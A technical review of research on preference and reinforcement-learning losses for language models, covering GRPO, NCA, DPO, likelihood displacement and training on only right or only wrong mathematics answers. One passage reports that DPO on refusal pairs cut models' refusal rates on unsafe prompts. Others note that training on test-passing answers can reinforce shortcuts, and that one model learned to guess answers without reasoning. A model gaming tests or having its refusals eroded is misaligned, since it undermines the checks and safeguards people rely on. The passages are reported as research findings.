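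RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a much faster fall in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As entropy fell, RAFT++ tried fewer different solutions and had fewer new successes to learn from. Loosening the upper limit on the probability ratio kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ late in training, even though it still trained only on right answers. Making wrong answers less likely is thus only one way to preserve variety. Experiments that train on only right or only wrong answers examine this effect more directly.

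To find out why GRPO beats Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of Reinforce at a time on the LLaMA model. Removing prompts whose four answers were all wrong improved training reward the most, while removing those whose four answers were all right did little. When every answer is wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four with no right answer to raise, and the lost probability may well go to other wrong answers. The result is therefore evidence against penalizing wrong answers on their own, but not against contrasting them with right ones, which the improved version still does for prompts with both.

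Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring all-wrong groups, whose rewards all become zero once the mean is subtracted. This is hard to reconcile with their result for Reinforce with only the mean subtracted, which also gives every response in such a group a weight of zero, yet did not improve the reward and drifted further from the starting model. GRPO differs from that version only in dividing by the standard deviation, and they found that this division mattered little when they added it to Reinforce without the all-right and all-wrong groups. The weights within mixed groups may matter more than they conclude.

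## NCA: keeping good responses from losing probability

RAFT and A-LoL raise the probability of a good response directly. DPO, InfoNCA and MPO raise only its share of the group, which can grow even as the model becomes less likely to write the response. In their own runs, Chen and colleagues saw the likelihood of the preferred responses fall during training under both DPO and InfoNCA. They proposed a second loss, NCA, which treats each response separately.

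### Scores that can sink together

Adding the same constant to every score in a group multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Any loss built only from the shares therefore has the same value whatever the constant. In the running example at τ = 1, InfoNCA reaches its minimum with either of these sets of scores:

| Response | Share | Scores, first set | Scores, second set |
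|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | 0.726 | 1.07 | −3.93 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | 0.267 | 0.07 | −4.93 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | 0.005 | −3.93 | −8.93 |
| y_4 (reward 2) | 0.002 | −4.93 | −9.93 |

If β = 0.1, the first set makes the response rated 8 about 43,000 times as likely as before training, and the second set makes it less likely by a factor of e^39.

The loss doesn't favor the second set either. InfoNCA's gradients on the scores in a group sum to zero, so if each score moved independently, the mean would stay at 0 and training would end at 3, 2, −2 and −3. But all four scores depend on the same parameters, so an update can lower all of them at once, and the loss has no term that would raise them again.

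### Judging one response at a time

InfoNCA comes from guessing which of K responses the optimal model wrote. For NCA, Chen and colleagues change the problem. The guesser sees one response, which is equally likely to come from π_opt or from the reference model μ. The chance that it came from π_opt is

π_opt / (π_opt + μ) = σ(log(π_opt/μ))

With the trained model in place of π_opt and β = 1, the guess is σ(s). No other response appears in the formula, so a constant added to the score has nothing to cancel against and changes the guess. The same reweighting of samples as in InfoNCA then gives

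L_NCA = −(the sum of t_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i) over all i)

The first term pulls each score up with weight t_i. The second pushes each score down with weight 1/K, whatever the reward. Since the derivative of log σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), the total push on a score is

t_i · (1 − σ(s_i)) − (1/K) · σ(s_i)

Every score starts at 0, where σ is ½, so the first push is ½ · (t_i − 1/K), half of InfoNCA's. The two forces balance when σ(s_i)/(1 − σ(s_i)) equals K · t_i. The left side is exp(s_i), so the score settles at ln(K · t_i).

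| Response | First push, τ = 1 | Resting score, τ = 1 | Resting score, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | +0.238 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | +0.009 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | −0.123 | −3.93 | −0.53 |
| y_4 (reward 2) | −0.124 | −4.93 | −0.73 |

At τ = 1, these are the first set of scores from the earlier table. NCA determines the scores themselves, while InfoNCA determines only the differences between them. Under NCA, each bad response's score settles at a finite value, whereas under MPO it falls without limit.

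The best response in a group always has a target of at least 1/K, so its resting score is never below zero. Other good responses can have resting scores below zero. At τ = 0.5, the response rated 7 has a target of 0.119 and a resting score of −0.74, so it ends up less likely than before training. The best response keeps its probability even if the whole group is bad. In a group rated 4, 3, 2 and 1, the response rated 4 has a resting score of 0.95 at τ = 1.

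The loss pushes a fallen score back up much more strongly for good responses than for bad ones. If the score of the response rated 8 falls to −1, the loss pushes it up by 0.46. The upward push on the response rated 2 can never exceed that response's target of 0.002.

The resting scores also depend on dividing by μ. Chen and colleagues tried NCA without this division, using β · log π_θ(y|x) as the score. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so no response could reach a positive resting score, and the loss would keep raising the scores of the best responses. The KL divergence from μ rose from 0.39 to 3.32, and the MT-bench score fell from 7.52 to 5.82.

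### What NCA changed in practice

On UltraFeedback, NCA did about as well as InfoNCA. Its scores of 7.52 on MT-bench and 90.3 percent on AlpacaEval were slightly lower than InfoNCA's, but it won slightly more often against one-pair DPO than InfoNCA did.

The difference appeared on reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained two models on about 220,000 preference pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. With pairs, InfoNCA at small τ is DPO, so they compared NCA with DPO. The averages cover eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. HumanEval tests coding, and SVAMP contains elementary word problems.

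| Training | Mistral-7B, average | Mixtral-8x7B, average | Mixtral, HumanEval | Mixtral, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.5 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| DPO | 25.5 | 50.1 | 47.6 | 67.3 |
| NCA | 35.7 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 86.8 |

The likelihood of the preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the scores, because in reasoning tasks the preferred response is often the correct answer and few others are correct. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the likelihood independently of the rest of the loss. On Mixtral, NCA gained only 1.6 points, and most of its lead over DPO comes from DPO lowering the score. On the 7B model, two sets of elementary word problems account for 9.6 of the 11.2 points NCA gained.

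These runs used the pairwise version of NCA, in which the winner has a target of 1 and the loser a target of 0. The winner's score settles at ln 2, about 0.69. The push on the loser's score is −½ · σ(s_l), which shrinks as the score falls but never reaches zero. The loser's score therefore has no finite resting point, so such a point can't explain the improvement on these benchmarks.

Keeping preferred responses from losing probability also preserves their mistakes. One of the paper's examples asks how often the word "a" occurs in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The right answer is two, but the preferred response in the data, which GPT-4 rated 9, gives three, and so does the NCA-trained model. The DPO-trained model gives eleven.

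### Where the removed probability goes

When training makes a bad response less likely, other text must become more likely. For a single next token, the logits change in the reverse of the way they do in good-only training. With step size η, the logit of the rejected token y falls by η · (1 − p_y) and the logit of every other token i rises by η · p_i, so the logit of the most likely of these other tokens rises most.

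Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" a model prefers a wrong answer and gives a small probability to an absurd one. With η = 1, one step has these effects:

| Next token | Before | After pushing "cat" down | After pushing "112" down |
|---|---|---|---|
| "112" | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| "102" | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| "the" | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| "cat" | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Lowering the probability of the likely token "112" raises the probability of every other token, including the right answer. Lowering the probability of "cat" frees less than one percentage point, but "112" gains ten points, most of which come from "102".

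Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that pushing down a rejected output always raises the probability of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs tend to lose probability when the distribution is already concentrated on a few outputs, and the effect is worse the less likely the rejected output was.

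DPO also pushes up the preferred response, which can cancel the squeeze. If "102" is the preferred token and "cat" the rejected one after the same prefix, the terms in p_i cancel, so only the logits of these two tokens change, and the probability of "102" rises to 0.41. The cancellation fails once the two responses diverge, because their later tokens follow different prefixes. Ren and Sutherland expect the squeeze to dominate when these prefixes are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

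Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They tracked the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text, and all of these ended up less likely. To find where the probability went, they took the model's most likely next token after each prefix of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90. The tokens follow prefixes the model didn't write, so they don't necessarily form a sensible text together. The result therefore shows where the probability went, but not what the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration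 of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

They first made the bad responses more likely by fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that DPO no longer pushed down responses that were already very unlikely. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the resulting model with one trained the usual way. Before DPO, it won 47 percent of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO it won 69 percent according to ChatGPT and 60 percent according to Claude, and after six epochs 67 and 54 percent. This result counts against the view that training should never make a bad response more likely, since doing so temporarily gave a better final model here.

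### When the good and bad responses are alike

Different prefixes can't fully explain why preferred responses lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) eliminated prefix differences by training on one prompt with one-token answers, and the preferred token still lost probability. They call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to an equally good response and catastrophic if it goes to a much worse one.

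For each prompt, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement. Razin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the average of the largest falls in the preferred token's probability.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
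|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

The first fall is the largest but the least worrying, because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the third case, a model trained to prefer "No" became more likely to answer "Yes".

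A network computes a token's logit as the inner product of two vectors, one for the text so far and one for the token. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Any component the two token vectors share cancels, and the update also raises the logits of other tokens whose vectors point in the remaining direction.

A simplified one-dimensional example makes the reversal easier to see. Suppose a single number h represents agreement, and each unit increase in h changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 2, −1 and −2. Raising h is the only way to favor "No" over "Never", but it favors "Yes" even more. If the three responses start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, raising h by one unit changes them to about 0.70, 0.30 and 0.01. The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 17 to 46, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model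 now usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. If H(y) is the sum of the vectors that the network computes before each token of response y, the score is the inner product of H(y_w) and H(y_l) minus the squared length of H(y_w), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took sets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each set. On every model, sets with higher scores produced a larger fall in the probability of the preferred responses, and in the sets with low scores that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

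Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when it trains them to prefer refusals. They had two instruction-tuned models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and labeled refusals as better. For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO then cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B. The models had written all these responses themselves, so on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement.

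Razin and colleagues prevented the drop either by keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores or by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred responses. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did, but the rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15 percent of the pairs.

Preference training often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. In groups of rated responses, a response rated just below the best one may therefore do more harm than one that clearly fails. Lowering the probability of a response rated 7 because the group contains an 8 resembles training on two refusals, if the network also represents the two responses similarly.

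### When pushing down helps

The part of a loss that lowers responses' probabilities can be useful even when its gradient points away from where training is going. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separated this part from the part that raises probabilities in several losses. They used the finished model's answers to held-out prompts as the endpoint of a run. At earlier checkpoints, they compared each part's gradient with the gradient that would make those answers more likely.

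When a model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the upward part accounted for most of its movement towards its final answers. On related prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the upward part at first moved the model towards its final answers while the downward part moved it away, and later in training the directions reversed. Removing the downward part early lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the upward part late. Wang and colleagues infer that each part restrains the other while the other is moving the model towards its final answers.

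In PPO and GRPO, the part that pushes probabilities down opposed the final answers throughout. The paper interprets this as a sign that it keeps the model exploring, though the measurement can't show whether the exploration finds anything better.

They also tried a version of DPO that moves gradually from the upward part to the downward part during training. It had higher win rates than ordinary DPO on all the models tested, over three runs each. This seems at odds with the removal experiments, where removing either part did harm, because the schedule omits the downward part at the start and the upward part at the end. Perhaps the gradual change matters, or the doubled weight on the part that remains. A local analysis of one downward push isn't enough to establish its effect over a whole run.

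Other recent work tries to limit the harmful pushes while keeping the useful ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but often not small enough to prevent the effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before the update. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives special treatment to pairs with a low margin between the responses.

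Several remedies protect the preferred response instead:

- *ACPO* (2026), another method for vision-language models, treats the two responses asymmetrically. Under standard DPO the preferred response's score declined markedly after 1,000 steps, while under ACPO it stayed comparatively steady and the rejected response's score absorbed most of the change.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a regularizer that kept preferred responses about as likely as before under DPO. A significant part of the displacement came from a few outlier tokens whose probability had collapsed.
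- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a function f of the ratio π_θ/μ. To resist displacement, f must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. The KL penalty's function, t · log t, has its minimum at about 0.37. The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, and the main experiments used one model and one dataset.

### Whether a finite target limits the damage

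In principle, a finite target for a bad response should help, because once the response reaches it, the loss stops pushing the response down and the squeeze ends. The target must also fix the response's own score, because a finite target for the gap between two responses, as in conservative DPO, still allows both scores to fall while the gap stays the same.

NCA meets that requirement in theory, but its experiments hardly tested it. The reasoning runs gave the rejected response no target. The UltraFeedback defaults were τ = 0.01 and β = 0.01, which give the response rated 2 in the running example a resting score of about −599. Reaching that score on a 300-token text would require lowering the log-probability by about 200 per token, which no training run would do. Chen and colleagues tried larger values of τ in their grid search, but the MT-bench scores from that search provide little evidence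 about displacement in reasoning.

The formula suggests that a response's target protects it early in training only when τ is large. At τ = 1, the first push on the response rated 2 is −0.124, compared with −0.125 if its target were zero. At τ = 5, the first push is about half as strong. The score measures change from μ, so this push is equally strong whether the response was likely or very unlikely under μ, and squeezing does most harm when the response is very unlikely. The push stops after a smaller fall when β is larger. For a 300-token response at τ = 1, it stops after log-probability has fallen by an average of 0.016 per token if β = 1, but only after 1.6 per token if β = 0.01.

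The experiments support keeping the good response from losing probability and leaving out pairs of near-identical responses more strongly than they support giving bad responses a finite target. A finite target could also help when τ and β are both large, but so far this is an inference from the loss.

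## Training on only right or only wrong answers in mathematics

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of bad responses. Mathematics allows a more direct test because a program can check a model's final answer against the known one. Researchers can then train one copy of the model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong answers.

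### Checkable answers and the group mean

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program marks every final answer right or wrong. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same reward, even tokens in correct steps of a solution that ends in a wrong answer.

GRPO, the method compared with RAFT earlier, weights each solution by its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation. If a fraction p of the group is right, the weights are

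right answer: +√((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

GRPO gives more weight to each answer of the rarer kind, right or wrong, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If seven are right, each has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong answer has −2.65.

When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, each has a weight of zero. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight solutions to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9 percent of the problems in one set and 27.1 percent in the other had both right and wrong answers. All-wrong groups are common early in training, according to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), and all-right groups become more common as the model improves.

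### Pass@k

Researchers often score these models by pass@k, the fraction of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is right. Drawing exactly k solutions gives a noisy estimate. The usual method draws a larger number n, counts the c right ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over the problems

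C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four solutions is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k depends on how varied the model's answers are. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50 percent at every k. A model that solves each problem 40 percent of the time has a lower pass@1, but its pass@8 is 98 percent.

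### Splitting the reward in two

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the usual loss into two parts. For each problem x,

positive part: −(the sum of π_θ(y|x) over the right solutions)

negative part: +(the sum of π_θ(y|x) over the wrong solutions)

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only right answers (positive sample reinforcement) and, separately, on only wrong answers (negative sample reinforcement). They used the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with eight solutions per problem. They also trained the model with PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of answer. For testing, they drew 256 solutions to each problem in MATH and in two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

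| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
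| Right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on only wrong answers raised MATH accuracy by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO and GRPO did. Training on only right answers also raised pass@1, but the model's pass@k on MATH was lower than the untrained model's from k = 4 onwards. Entropy on held-out problems dropped quickly during training on right answers and stayed close to its original level during training on wrong answers.

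Training on only wrong answers matches the original model on MATH at k = 128 and 256, so Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as an improvement at every k. The AIME differences at k = 256 are also small. The scores correspond to solving 14 of the 30 problems before training, 13 after training on right answers, and 16 after training on wrong ones. The 5.7-point loss on MATH after training on only right answers is better evidence that such training reduces variety.

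Weighted-REINFORCE, in the last row of the table, uses both parts but multiplies the positive part by 0.1. Its scores were best or tied for best on MATH up to k = 64, and best on AIME at every k except 1.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode turned off. Training on only wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0 percent and GRPO raised it to 93.9 percent, while training on only right answers did not improve it. The model already scored 94.5 percent with the mode on, so training only had to bring out an existing ability.

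### What a single answer changes

Zhu and colleagues derive the same pushes on token logits as in good-only training, multiplied by the sampled token's probability p_y, because their loss uses probabilities instead of log-probabilities. A right answer therefore pushes the sampled token's logit up by p_y · (1 − p_y) and every other token's logit down by p_y times that token's own probability. A wrong answer reverses both signs. In the earlier example, where the model has to continue "17 × 6 =", the pushes are

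| Next token | Probability | Push from a right answer with "102" | Push from a wrong answer with "112" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "112" | 0.70 | −0.140 | −0.210 |
| "102" | 0.20 | +0.160 | +0.140 |
| "the" | 0.09 | −0.018 | +0.063 |
| "cat" | 0.01 | −0.002 | +0.007 |

Training on either right or wrong answers makes "102" more likely relative to "112", but only training on wrong answers raises the probability of "the", which could begin another correct continuation. Training on wrong answers therefore preserves variety, although it also raises the probability of nonsensical tokens such as "cat".

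Training against a wrong answer removes one option, and the model's existing preferences determine what replaces it. Suppose the right answer has probability a, and training removes a wrong answer of probability p while the rest keep their proportions. The right answer's probability becomes a/(1 − p). If a is 0.3 and p is 0.5, it doubles to 0.6. If a is 0.001 and the most common wrong answer has probability 0.05, removing that answer raises it only to 0.00105. In the second case, training would have to remove nearly all the probability on wrong answers before the right answer became likely.

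However, the two losses have identical gradients when averaged over everything the model could write. For any problem, the probabilities of all right and all wrong solutions add up to one, so the negative part equals the positive part plus a constant. The different results must therefore come from practical details, such as the small number of samples or the several updates made with each batch.

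Sampling noise could explain much of the difference. Suppose a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, using either of two methods. If it samples eight answers, all eight are right 92 percent of the time. Training on those right answers favors whichever method came up more often, so the next batch contains more of it and a chance lead can grow. Training only on wrong answers usually doesn't have this effect, because there are usually no wrong answers to this problem to train on.

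If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, right answers are rare, but each one shows the model what to do. Wrong answers are plentiful, but making one less likely usually gives the model little information about the right answer. On this account, training on wrong answers should work well for a model that is often right and badly for one that is almost always wrong.

### Models that are rarely right

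Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of dependence in *Mirage or Method?*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained for 300 steps in each run, either on mathematics or on SynLogic, a dataset of logic puzzles. The standard method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. In the other two runs, they removed either the right or the wrong answers from the update. KOR-Bench, in the table, is a set of reasoning tests designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

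| Model and test | Before | Both kinds | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

On SynLogic, training on only wrong answers produced no measurable gain in either model, while training on only right answers produced more than half of the gain from using both. Qwen's entropy stayed high when it trained on only wrong answers, but its accuracy was poor, since varied attempts are useful only if some of them succeed.

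Wu and colleagues explain the results by how well the model already does on the task, measured by pass@k before training. They class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet it gained 4.4 points on MATH500 from training on only wrong answers, slightly more than from only right ones. This result doesn't fit their classification, but it may still fit their explanation, because a model that starts at 32.5 percent already does much better on the task than one that starts at 0.8 percent.

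The test leaves out learning from all-wrong groups, which get zero weight under GRPO-style weighting and must have been very common on SynLogic. Zhu and colleagues turned off reward normalization and gave every wrong answer a weight of −1. *Know What You Know* (2026) does the same for all-wrong groups and then scales the weight according to entropy. It is doubtful that this would help a weak model, since Xiong and colleagues found that removing all-wrong groups from Reinforce helped more than removing all-right ones.

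### Generalization, length and stability

Mu and colleagues ran the same comparison on two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long solutions from DeepSeek's R1. They calculated GRPO's weights for the whole group and then dropped either the right or the wrong answers. The "other tests" column below averages four benchmarks outside the training domain, two of which are also in mathematics. They made the noisy prompts by inserting many copies of a misleading instruction, such as to add 1 to the final answer. The noise scores average four tests for each model.

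| Training | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, other tests | 1.5B, noisy prompts | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, other tests | 7B, noisy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 42.6 |
| Both kinds | 36.4 | 44.9 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 64.7 | 44.4 |
| Wrong only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| Right only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 49.2 | 61.3 | 42.7 |

On AIME 2024, training on wrong answers alone worked about as well as training on both right and wrong answers, and it worked better on noisy prompts. Right answers helped the models fit the training conditions, which limited solutions to 8,192 tokens. When Mu and colleagues imposed the same limit at test time, the smaller model lost 3.8 points on AIME 2024 after training on right answers and 5.3 after training on wrong ones.

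They also trained the smaller model in three stages with increasing length limits. Using only wrong answers in all three stages gave an average of 49.0 over ten tests, compared with 47.5 for standard training. Using only wrong answers in the first two stages and both right and wrong answers in the last gave 49.6.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion with three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. As in the other studies, training on only right answers reduced entropy quickly, while training on only wrong answers preserved it. Responses also became shorter with right answers and longer with wrong ones. For the 7B model distilled from R1, training on wrong answers gave a lower reward on the training problems but better validation scores than training on right answers.

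Yet neither kind of answer was enough by itself. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone improved the reward less than training on both. On the distilled 7B model, it reduced reasoning ability, increasingly so as training continued. Right answers alone taught Qwen3-8B-Base to guess the final answer without showing any reasoning, while wrong answers alone eventually made it write garbled text. The small upward push on "cat" would produce such garbling if it accumulated over many updates.

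Mu and colleagues trained the same distilled 7B model successfully on wrong answers. Their GRPO weights ignore groups in which every answer is wrong, and they chose the checkpoint with the best validation score. Tang and colleagues based their loss on the one from Zhu and colleagues, and they report a decline over the course of the run. The difference in loss or in how they reported results could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance fall after hundreds of steps on wrong answers alone, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE, which adds a small amount of training on right answers, so that amount may be enough to prevent the decline.

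The weight given to wrong answers matters even when training also uses right ones. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs with identical settings that emphasized wrong answers. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different weightings of the two and got the best validation results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. In their main comparison, Weighted-REINFORCE's average score across five benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's on all three models. They chose each run's checkpoint by its scores on those same benchmarks, so these small gains are weak evidence.

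### Which wrong answers help

*ResRL* (2026) tries to protect what wrong answers share with right ones. It compares the network's internal representation of each token in a wrong answer with the representations in right answers. It then adjusts how strongly training lowers the token's probability according to how much of its representation the right answers don't account for. The paper reports gains over negative sample reinforcement in mathematics of 9.4 percent in average accuracy over 16 samples and 7.0 percent in pass@128.

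Wrong solutions that resemble right ones can also be useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses DPO to further train models that have already had reinforcement learning, pairing right solutions with wrong ones. Only the selection of well-formatted, coherent and plausible wrong solutions improved all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of the other selections lowered the average from 24.5 to 23.4 and 22.5. The benefit of plausible wrong solutions seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that pairs of similar responses cause the preferred response to lose probability. Perhaps the useful pairs are similar in style but differ clearly in the network's representations.

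In some tasks, a check can only confirm that an answer is wrong. For example, a program that passes its unit tests may still have a bug that they miss. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats passing answers as unlabeled and lowers the probability of only the failing ones. It multiplies each penalty by the fraction of the group that passed, so an all-wrong group again has no effect. With such incomplete checks, the method had better pass@k than the alternatives in coding, logic and mathematics. Training only on passing answers would be risky here because it would reinforce any shortcut that passes the tests.

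### When a low reward means worse, not wrong

In graded preference data, a response with a low reward isn't necessarily wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that subtracting a mean from a reward model's scores can give the same response a positive value in one batch and a negative value in another. With right-or-wrong rewards, the sign can't flip this way, because a right answer's reward is never below the mean.

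GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. In the running example, with rewards of 8, 7, 3 and 2, the response rated 2 gets a weight of −1.18. In a group rated 6, 6, 6 and 5, the response rated 5 is only slightly worse than the others, but it gets −1.73, the same weight as a wrong answer grouped with three right ones.

The benefit of removing a response also depends on what the model would write instead. Let R be the model's average reward on a prompt, and suppose training removes a response with probability p and reward r while the rest keep their proportions. The new average is

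(R − p · r)/(1 − p) = R + p · (R − r)/(1 − p)

Removing a response raises the average reward of the model's own responses to a prompt, R, only if the removed response's reward, r, is below R. A wrong answer in mathematics has the lowest possible reward, so removing it can't lower the average. But if the model's own responses would average 2.5, removing a response rated 3 lowers the average, even if 3 is below the mean of its group.

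When the model wrote the responses in a group, the group mean is an estimate of R, though a rough one with only four responses. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so the group mean there may be far from R. The experiments that trained on only wrong answers all used the model's own samples, so they are stronger evidence for lowering the probability of below-average responses in on-policy groups than in UltraFeedback's groups.

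Training only on good responses probably reduces variety with other kinds of reward too, because raising a sampled token's probability lowers the probabilities of the alternatives whatever the reward measures. This may matter less for a chat model, because a person asking for advice usually reads a single response, whereas a high pass@256 is valuable when a checker can find the one right answer. Zhu and colleagues leave open how positive or negative training alone would perform with graded rewards.

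## FlowRL and filtered targets: whether wrong answers keep any probability

Unlike the experiments that trained on only right or only wrong answers, two methods from late 2025 first specify the distribution of answers a reasoning model should end up with, then choose a loss to approach it. FlowRL's target weights each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward, so wrong answers keep some probability. The other method uses a filtered target, which gives wrong answers zero probability and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

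### How much each target leaves

Suppose the base model μ, before reinforcement learning, solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The exponential target is the optimum of the usual objective, μ(y|x) · exp(r/τ)/Z(x). Call 1/τ its strength. At strength 5, right answers get a weight of e^5, or 148.4, and wrong ones a weight of 1:

right answers: 0.2 · 148.4 = 29.68

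wrong answers: 0.8 · 1 = 0.8

share left on wrong answers: 0.8/(29.68 + 0.8) = 2.6 percent

Filtering gives wrong answers zero probability and makes each right answer five times as likely. The FlowRL and filtered targets both cover every response the model could write, while InfoNCA's soft targets cover only the responses in one group.

| Base success rate | Wrong answers' share, strength 5 | Strength 10 | Filtered |
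|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 87% | 4.3% | 0 |

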